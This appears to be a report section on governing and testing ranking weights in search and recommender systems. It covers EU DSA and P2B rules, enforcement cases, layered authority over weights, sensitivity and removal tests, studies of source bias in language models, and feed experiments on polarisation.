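In December 2026, the most important provisions are two in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms generally, and one in the older platform-to-business (P2B) regulation.

| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms, except most small firms; not search engines | Main parameters, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing them | The actual weights and the minor parameters |
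| DSA, Article 38 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | At least one option without profiling for each recommender system | Which option is the default, and how the other one ranks |
| P2B regulation, Article 5 | Marketplaces and similar services; search engines | Main parameters and their relative importance, explained to the businesses being ranked | The algorithm, and details that would help people manipulate results |

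Article 27 requires platforms to put the explanation in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The explanation must cover at least the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them at any time, with a control easy to reach from the feed or list itself.

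None of this requires a company to publish its weights. A platform could write that replies count for more than likes because they show stronger interest, and that statement would have stayed true when X cut the weight of a reply from 27 likes to 10. The law firm Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* confirms that platforms needn't describe every parameter. Article 27 also doesn't require them to disclose effective weights, which readers would need to know what moves the ranking. Verfassungsblog (2023) doubted from the start that Article 27 would produce meaningful transparency, and thought the result would depend on how companies and regulators interpreted it.

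Article 38 lets users choose whether a feed relies on profiling, but it doesn't let them set the weights. Profiling means using personal data automatically to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A feed that shows everyone in the country the day's most-shared posts involves no profiling, so it could satisfy the article while still favoring the angriest posts. A chronological feed would also satisfy it.

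The DSA also doesn't cover many systems that need weights. A hospital's internal search tool is not an online platform, because it doesn't spread users' material to the public, and neither is a newspaper that ranks only its own articles. Both organisations would have to adopt such rules voluntarily.

### Enforcement

Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, its obligation to provide the non-profiling option (CURIA, *Amazon EU Sarl*, 2025). The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

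In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram made their non-profiled feeds hard to reach and switched people back to the profiled version after they had left it. The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed, and Meta said it would appeal.

In guidelines from September 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) similarly advises platforms to present the options equally, without nudging people towards profiling, and to stop collecting data to profile those who have switched it off. The guidelines aren't binding, but national data protection authorities wrote them together and are likely to apply them.

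The Commission's enforcement has concentrated on duties wider than recommender transparency. Buza and Giardini (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess systemic risks adequately, a separate obligation. In an earlier edition, they report that it opened proceedings in February against Shein, another shopping platform, partly over alleged failures of recommender transparency.

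### The platform-to-business rules

The P2B regulation has applied since July 2020 and is still in force. Article 27 of the DSA overlaps with it, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that the DSA mainly protects consumers, whereas the P2B ranking rules are only for businesses. Article 5 of the P2B regulation lets a hotel or online shop find out which factors matter most to its ranking and whether it can pay to improve it.

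The regulation's future is uncertain. The Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025, arguing that the DSA had made parts of it redundant, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. EU leaders wanted agreement before the end of 2026, according to a June note by the Council of the EU. On October 21, the Council, which represents the member states, settled on a negotiating position that would repeal parts of the regulation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported on November 24 that negotiations could begin only once Parliament had adopted its own position. The leaders' deadline therefore looks unrealistic.

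Repealing the P2B regulation could leave two gaps. Article 27 of the DSA doesn't cover search engines, so if Article 5 of the P2B regulation disappeared entirely, nothing in the DSA would replace their duty to explain how they rank websites. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the DMA also borrows its definitions of search engines and intermediaries from the P2B regulation, and suggests rewriting them at the same time. Under the current definitions, an AI system that answers without citing websites may not count as a search engine, and a shopping agent that visits retailers' sites for a customer may not count as an intermediary, even though both can rank products without showing users a list.

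### Choice of ranking elsewhere

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, go further than Article 38 in one respect, because they require providers to let users choose or delete the labels the system has attached to them. Providers must also offer either an option that doesn't use personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Deleting the label "football fan" is closer to adjusting a weight than switching off the whole feed is. The rules also require providers to promote "mainstream" values, so the state limits the ranking while giving users some control.

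A law New York passed in 2024 instead changes the default, barring platforms from showing people under 18 feeds ranked using their data unless a parent consents. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Since most people keep the default, the law should affect far more feeds than a right to opt out would, but it gives the decision to the parent rather than the child.

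### Dividing the authority

No single setter is good at everything, so it makes sense to divide the decision among them. The law sets limits, the operator sets a range, the client chooses within it, and the user adjusts what is left.

| Layer | What it decides | Example for the search about a new treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Law | What nobody may do | No undisclosed payment for a higher position |
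| Operator | The permitted range | Reliability weight between 0.2 and 0.7 |
| Client | The default, and how far its users may move it | Hospital: default 0.6, staff may choose 0.5 to 0.7 |
| User | The weight for a search | A nurse lowers it to 0.5 to find newer material |

With relevance fixed at 0.3, the nurse's change puts the official guidance above the systematic review. The news report would rank first only if the weight on reliability fell below 0.425. The hospital doesn't permit a weight that low, but the newsroom can use the same system with reliability set to 0.2.

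Ranges should come from this kind of calculation, because a range of 0.5 to 0.7 means little until people know which results it can rank first. A client can make a user's slider useless by choosing a range within which the ranking never changes. For minimum requirements, each layer should be able to tighten the rule but not loosen it, so a nurse could demand more reliable sources but couldn't accept less reliable ones.

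AI companies already divide authority over their models in a similar way. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic sets the outer bounds, businesses that build on Claude adjust its behaviour within them, and users adjust it further as far as those businesses allow. Anthropic calls these businesses "operators", but in a ranking system they would be clients. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's fixed rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users'. Defaults rank below all of these and apply only if nobody has asked for something else.

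Both companies also reserve some protections for users. Under Anthropic's rules, a business can restrict what Claude helps with, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. The equivalent for a ranking would be a notice that clients couldn't remove, telling users that a profile has shaped the results. The comparison is imperfect because a language model has to interpret its instructions and can misjudge them, whereas software can reject a weight of 0.4 when the minimum is 0.5.

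When several layers of authority set the weights, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a bad result. If a nurse misses an important warning, the nurse can blame the hospital's default weights, the hospital can blame the range the operator set, and the operator can say that the law allowed it. The system should therefore record, with each result, which layer set each weight.

### Changing a weight

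Whoever has the authority, a change needs five things:

- **A named decider.** One person or committee approves the change and answers for it. People who would gain from it personally should not approve it. At Twitter, this rule would have excluded Musk from a decision about Musk's tweets.
- **A reason.** It should state the expected effect in terms that could prove wrong, such as "official guidance should appear in the top three for drug searches". "Improve quality" is too vague to check.
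- **A record.** This should contain the old and new weights, the effective weights before and after, the date and the decider. Changes to an attribute's scale belong in it too, since they also alter its effective weight.
- **Notice.** The people affected should hear in time to object. The P2B regulation generally requires at least 15 days' notice before a platform changes its terms for businesses, a reasonable model for changes that aren't urgent.
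- **A way back.** The operator should keep the previous profile ready to restore and decide beforehand what would make it do so. It should also leave users' own settings alone when it changes the default.

Small adjustments within an agreed range can go through quickly, with notice afterwards. Changes to the range, the default or a minimum requirement should take longer, because they bind people who may never open the settings.

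The procedure needs an exception for emergencies, or staff will ignore it the first time a harmful post spreads overnight. An engineer on duty could change a weight alone, but the change would expire after, say, 72 hours unless whoever normally sets the weights confirmed it. Without an expiry date, a temporary boost is easy to forget once the complaints stop. The organ network set its emergency change for lungs to expire after a year.

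## Checking that the weights do what was intended

A committee can follow every step of that procedure and still approve weights that don't produce the results it wanted. The tests below start with arithmetic on saved searches, which takes an afternoon, and end with experiments on people, which can take months. A reviewer should run them in this order, because weights that fail a quick test aren't ready for a longer one.

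### Moving the weights

Every weight is an estimate. The librarian's answers gave reliability a weight of 0.444 with sliders and 0.637 with pairwise comparisons, although the librarian's priorities hadn't changed. A sensitivity test checks whether the results change when a weight varies within a range like that.

Keep relevance at 0.3 and call the weight on reliability *r*, which leaves 0.7 − *r* for recency. Three of the four sources about the new treatment can come first, and their totals are:

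- systematic review: 0.42 + 0.65*r*
- official guidance: 0.60 + 0.30*r*
- news report: 0.94 − 0.50*r*

The review ranks above the news report when *r* exceeds 0.52 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.45, but it ranks above the guidance, as before, only when *r* exceeds about 0.51. The second threshold lies inside the librarian's range of 0.444 to 0.637, so the librarian's values don't determine whether the review or the guidance comes first. The operator's choice of elicitation procedure would decide that. If every weight in the range is equally likely, the review comes first 64% of the time and the guidance 36%. The news report never comes first within the range, so the librarian's answers do rule it out as the top result.

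A swap between the top two sources hardly matters to someone reading the whole list. If the system passes only two sources to a language model, the crossing at 0.45 matters more, because below 0.45 the news report replaces the review in the prompt. If the librarian can't choose between two sources that swap places at a crossing, the operator should treat them as tied and show both.

Scores are uncertain too. With the hospital's weights, the review scores 0.81 and the guidance 0.78. Raising the guidance's reliability score from 0.90 to 0.95 would add 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and produce a tie, yet few raters could justify choosing 0.90 over 0.95.

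With more attributes, a program can draw thousands of random sets of weights and scores from the plausible ranges, re-rank the results of a few hundred saved searches with each set, and count how often each source comes first. Some searches will always be close, but if the top result changes often in most searches, the weights need more work.

### Setting a weight to zero

A removal test sets one weight to zero, leaves the others alone and ranks the candidates again.

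| Weight set to zero | Hospital's order | Newsroom's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | Review, guidance, news report, preprint | News report, preprint, guidance, review |
| Relevance | Review and guidance tie, then news report, preprint | Unchanged |
| Reliability | Preprint, news report, then review and guidance tie | Unchanged |
| Recency | Unchanged | Review, guidance, preprint, news report |

The newsroom's profile gives half its weight to relevance and reliability, but removing either or both doesn't change the order of results for this search, which are sorted by date. Editors who thought the 0.2 weight on reliability was protecting their readers should know this before they approve the weights.

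The reviewer should count how often removing each attribute changes the results people see across many searches, since a single search is weak evidence. An attribute whose removal never changes the results may have too small a weight, or scores that hardly vary. It may also duplicate another attribute, which can make the test misleading. If two attributes measure nearly the same thing, removing only one changes the results little because the other still affects the ranking in much the same way, even though removing both could change them substantially. The reviewer should therefore remove closely correlated attributes together as well as separately.

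Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a ranking built on Google's classifiers for the tone of online comments, some of which overlapped. They dropped "severe toxicity" because it was nearly identical to "toxicity". Scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation were also strongly correlated, so the team gave each a weight of −1/18, for a total of −1/6, the same as fearmongering alone. At −1/6 each, whatever the three have in common would have counted three times.

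They also dropped "nuance" because the classifier mostly responded to a comment's length. A removal test wouldn't have caught this, since removing a preference for long comments does change the ranking. The reviewer also has to read the items that move furthest when a weight is set to zero and check that they differ in the intended way.

### Comparing clients' rankings

Clients with different weights should usually get different rankings, and a rank correlation measures how different. One common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The four sources make six pairs. The hospital and the newsroom agree on one, since both rank the news report above the preprint, so their tau is (1 − 5) ÷ 6 ≈ −0.67.

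Spearman's correlation uses the differences in position instead and gives −0.8 for the same lists, so a reviewer shouldn't compare a Spearman value with a tau. The public health agency's ranking has a tau of 0.67 with the hospital's and −0.33 with the newsroom's. Kendall's W measures agreement among three or more rankings, from 0 for no overall agreement to 1 for identical orders, and is 0.2 for these three clients.

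If the rankings for clients with very different weights have a correlation close to 1, the system may be failing to load their profiles, or the attributes on which they differ may have almost no effective weight. A low correlation between two hospitals with nearly the same weights suggests tiny differences are determining the order. The reviewer should also send one client's request twice, because a correlation below 1 between the two rankings means something other than the weights is changing the results.

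Kendall's tau gives every pair of posts equal weight, wherever the pair sits in the ranking. Fifty posts make 1,225 pairs, so two rankings that differ only in the order of their top two posts still have a tau of 0.998. The reviewer should also count how many of the top results two clients share. The hospital and the newsroom share neither of their top two.

Weights can also change the order a lot without changing it in the intended way. In two of Stray and colleagues' rankings, posts moved by an average of about 30% of the list's length, but a random shuffle would move them by about a third. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' value-ranked feeds had almost no correlation with X's order, yet people who had set the weights themselves often failed to recognise the resulting feed. Comparing a ranking with users' stated values, as Epstein and colleagues did for X, comes closer to testing whether the weights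 do what was intended.

### Whether the answer follows the ranking

A good ranking doesn't guarantee a good answer when a language model reads the results. In *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, which draws on work at the Chinese search company Baidu, Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain that individually good documents may repeat one another or bury the useful passage in irrelevant text. The researchers therefore evaluate the material given to the model separately from the finished answer. A reviewer who does the same can tell whether a bad answer came from the ranking or from the model.

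Models may overlook passages in the middle of a long prompt. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The gap was often larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4. Position barely affected the accuracy of models that reason at length before answering.

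Order matters even less in realistic retrieval. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, rearranged the top five passages in several ways, and no arrangement did significantly better than a random shuffle. So the order probably has little effect on the model's answer. The hospital puts the review first because it is reliable, but the model may rely on it no more than on the fifth passage. The weights affect the answer mainly by determining which passages get into the prompt.

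For more than 60% of the questions, the top ten passages found by meaning-based search included at least one that looked relevant but lacked the answer and was very likely to mislead the model. In a controlled test on one small model, adding such a passage lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Better retrieval methods found more of the right passages but also more harmful ones.

A model may also favour some sources over others, which acts like a weight that nobody set. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and research papers. To isolate the effect of the source, they compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. For example, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided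 Expedia.

The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected exactly one of the two. The model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better one came from an avoided source. This fell to 2% when the sources were swapped, and was 19% when both sources were neutral.

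Those items could still have differed in unmeasured ways, so the researchers also swapped the source labels without changing the text. The same product, hotel or paper did better under a preferred label in every model and category. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase was 27 points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts from invented sources. Most trusted government bodies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts, which may suit a hospital. But when a social media account's claim appeared twice, every model chose it over the government's. Showing the claim once but attributing it to two accounts had far less effect, so the models were mostly responding to repetition rather than to the number of sources. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*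 (2026) found that a claim's language usually didn't decide which claim models chose, but when it did, models often favoured the same languages.

Testing which sources a model follows is more reliable than asking it which ones it trusts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models Schuster and colleagues tested named one kind of source as more credible and then followed the other. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) also reports that stated and actual preferences often differed.

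**A test for the hospital.** The reviewer could take 100 questions on which a high-ranked and a low-ranked source disagree, and record which source the answer follows under each of these conditions:

| Change | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| None | Follow the higher-ranked source |
| Reverse the order of the passages | Stay the same |
| Include the lower-ranked passage twice | Stay the same |
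| Swap the labels of two sources that the profile scores equally | Stay the same |
| Swap the labels of a systematic review and a news report | Switch to the claim now labelled as the review |

The last row differs because the hospital wants reliability to count. If the model's answers follow the news report on 40 of the 100 questions, changing the ranking weights may not help, because the model already receives the review.

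Telling the model to ignore sources is a weak remedy. Khan and colleagues found such instructions largely ineffective, and in Song and colleagues' tests, telling models that a shop's web address had no bearing on its prices barely changed their choices. Supplying the missing price worked better, reducing the preference in all five models tested. Hiding web addresses and source names narrowed the gap between preferred and avoided sources by about 12 points. An operator could hide the names while the model compares equally reliable sources, then restore them as citations. Removing duplicate passages is also worthwhile, though copies with different wording are hard to detect.

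### Effects on people

Weights can pass all these tests and still fail to help anyone. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the experiment for which Stray and colleagues built their rankings, is the fullest test so far of whether different rankings change people's attitudes. They recruited 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned them to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the alternative rankings on all three platforms without the companies' help.

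The main outcome was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. In the table, the first two columns of results are in standard deviations, and the last three are in minutes of use a day. An asterisk marks results that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the ranking had no effect.

| Ranking | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
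|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| The same, and move toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Add posts that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add posts likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add news from reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
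| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Overall, polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations and people reported slightly worse experiences. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues also report a small rise in general social trust, but no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. The well-being result rules out all but very small average effects. The news knowledge result is less precise and is compatible with a change of up to about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction.

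The combined figures for time match those for the two constructive-post rankings alone almost to the last digit, so they probably cover only those two. A simple average of all five rankings gives a much smaller rise on X (0.13 minutes) and falls on Facebook (0.29 minutes) and Reddit (0.12 minutes).

The polarisation result is also fragile. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none had really changed and they were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing the 5% significance test. After a strict correction for testing ten outcomes, the worse user experience would still be statistically significant, but the fall in polarisation would not. All five estimates are in the same direction, which is some reassurance.

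Only the first two rankings changed the order of posts through weights alone, since the others brought in new posts. These two differed only in that one set the negative weights to zero, so comparing them tests the effect of removing those weights on real users. Polarisation fell significantly only with the negative weights in place, but the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* lists a single null result as the evidence on promoting civil posts alone.

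An earlier experiment on X made a more drastic change and produced a clearer result. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in Science in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 people for ten days and altered their feeds for the last seven. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The researchers moved all such posts far down the feed for one group, which cut exposure by 91%, and showed another group 23% more of them. Each group had its own control group.

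On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), seeing fewer of these posts warmed feelings towards the other party by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more cooled them by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). The intervals are wide, but a fluke is less likely because opposite changes had opposite effects. Engagement didn't change significantly. The final survey came a day after the experiment, so it's unknown how long the effect lasted.

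Stray and colleagues compare this with their own result of 1.5 degrees, but the two figures measure different things. Theirs is how much the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed, which happened partly because people cooled towards their own side. On its own, their result also narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

### How much a small effect is worth

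An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is too small to notice in any one person. A randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the altered rankings had no effect.

The effect could still matter across a whole platform. If polarisation follows a bell curve and the whole curve shifts down by that amount, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average falls from 2.28% to 2.13%, about 140,000 fewer people for every 100 million users. A platform can also keep a new ranking running indefinitely. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if every user has the new ranking, because less polarised users share less polarising material and writers adapt to what gets promoted. Their experiment also didn't change rankings on phones, where most people use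 social media.

But the experiment couldn't test any of those larger effects, and some could go in the opposite direction, since writers may also learn to fool the classifiers. Feelings changed, but there was no detectable change in empathy or support for violence, which are closer to the harms people fear.

Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 degrees with about two and a half years of the rise in American polarisation, and Zaske (2026), in *Social Media Research Tool Lowers the Political Temperature*, equates Piccardi and colleagues' two degrees with three years. These comparisons make the effects sound large mainly because the yearly rise is small, about 0.6 degrees. In the Challenge, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties averaged about 40 degrees, so a fall of 1.5 degrees leaves most of it in place.

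Whether the change is worth making therefore depends on its side effects. Moving toxic posts down reduced polarisation without a significant fall in user experience, so a platform has a reasonable case for trying it. Adding news had a similar effect on polarisation, but people reported worse experiences and knew no more about the news.

Most operators couldn't detect effects this small. A simple comparison would need about 21,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.027 standard deviations. The Challenge could use fewer people partly because it compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones. A hospital that split 200 nurses into two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, 15 times as large. It would do better to count specific events, such as searches in which a nurse missed a current safety warning, and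 to rely more on the earlier tests.

### Signing off a set of weights

Before approving the weights, the person responsible should be able to answer yes to each of these:

1. Do the top results hold across the plausible range of weights and scores, or have the stakeholders chosen between the alternatives where they don't?
2. Does setting each weight to zero change results in some real searches, and has someone read the items that moved?
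3. Can the clients' different purposes explain how far their rankings differ, especially in the top few places?
4. If a language model reads the results, does its answer follow the higher-ranked source when sources conflict, even after someone reverses the order or repeats a passage?
5. Has the operator named one outcome that should improve and one that must not get worse, with the size of change that would count and a date for checking?
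6. Will someone repeat the tests when the model, the scoring method or the collection changes, even if the weights stay the same?
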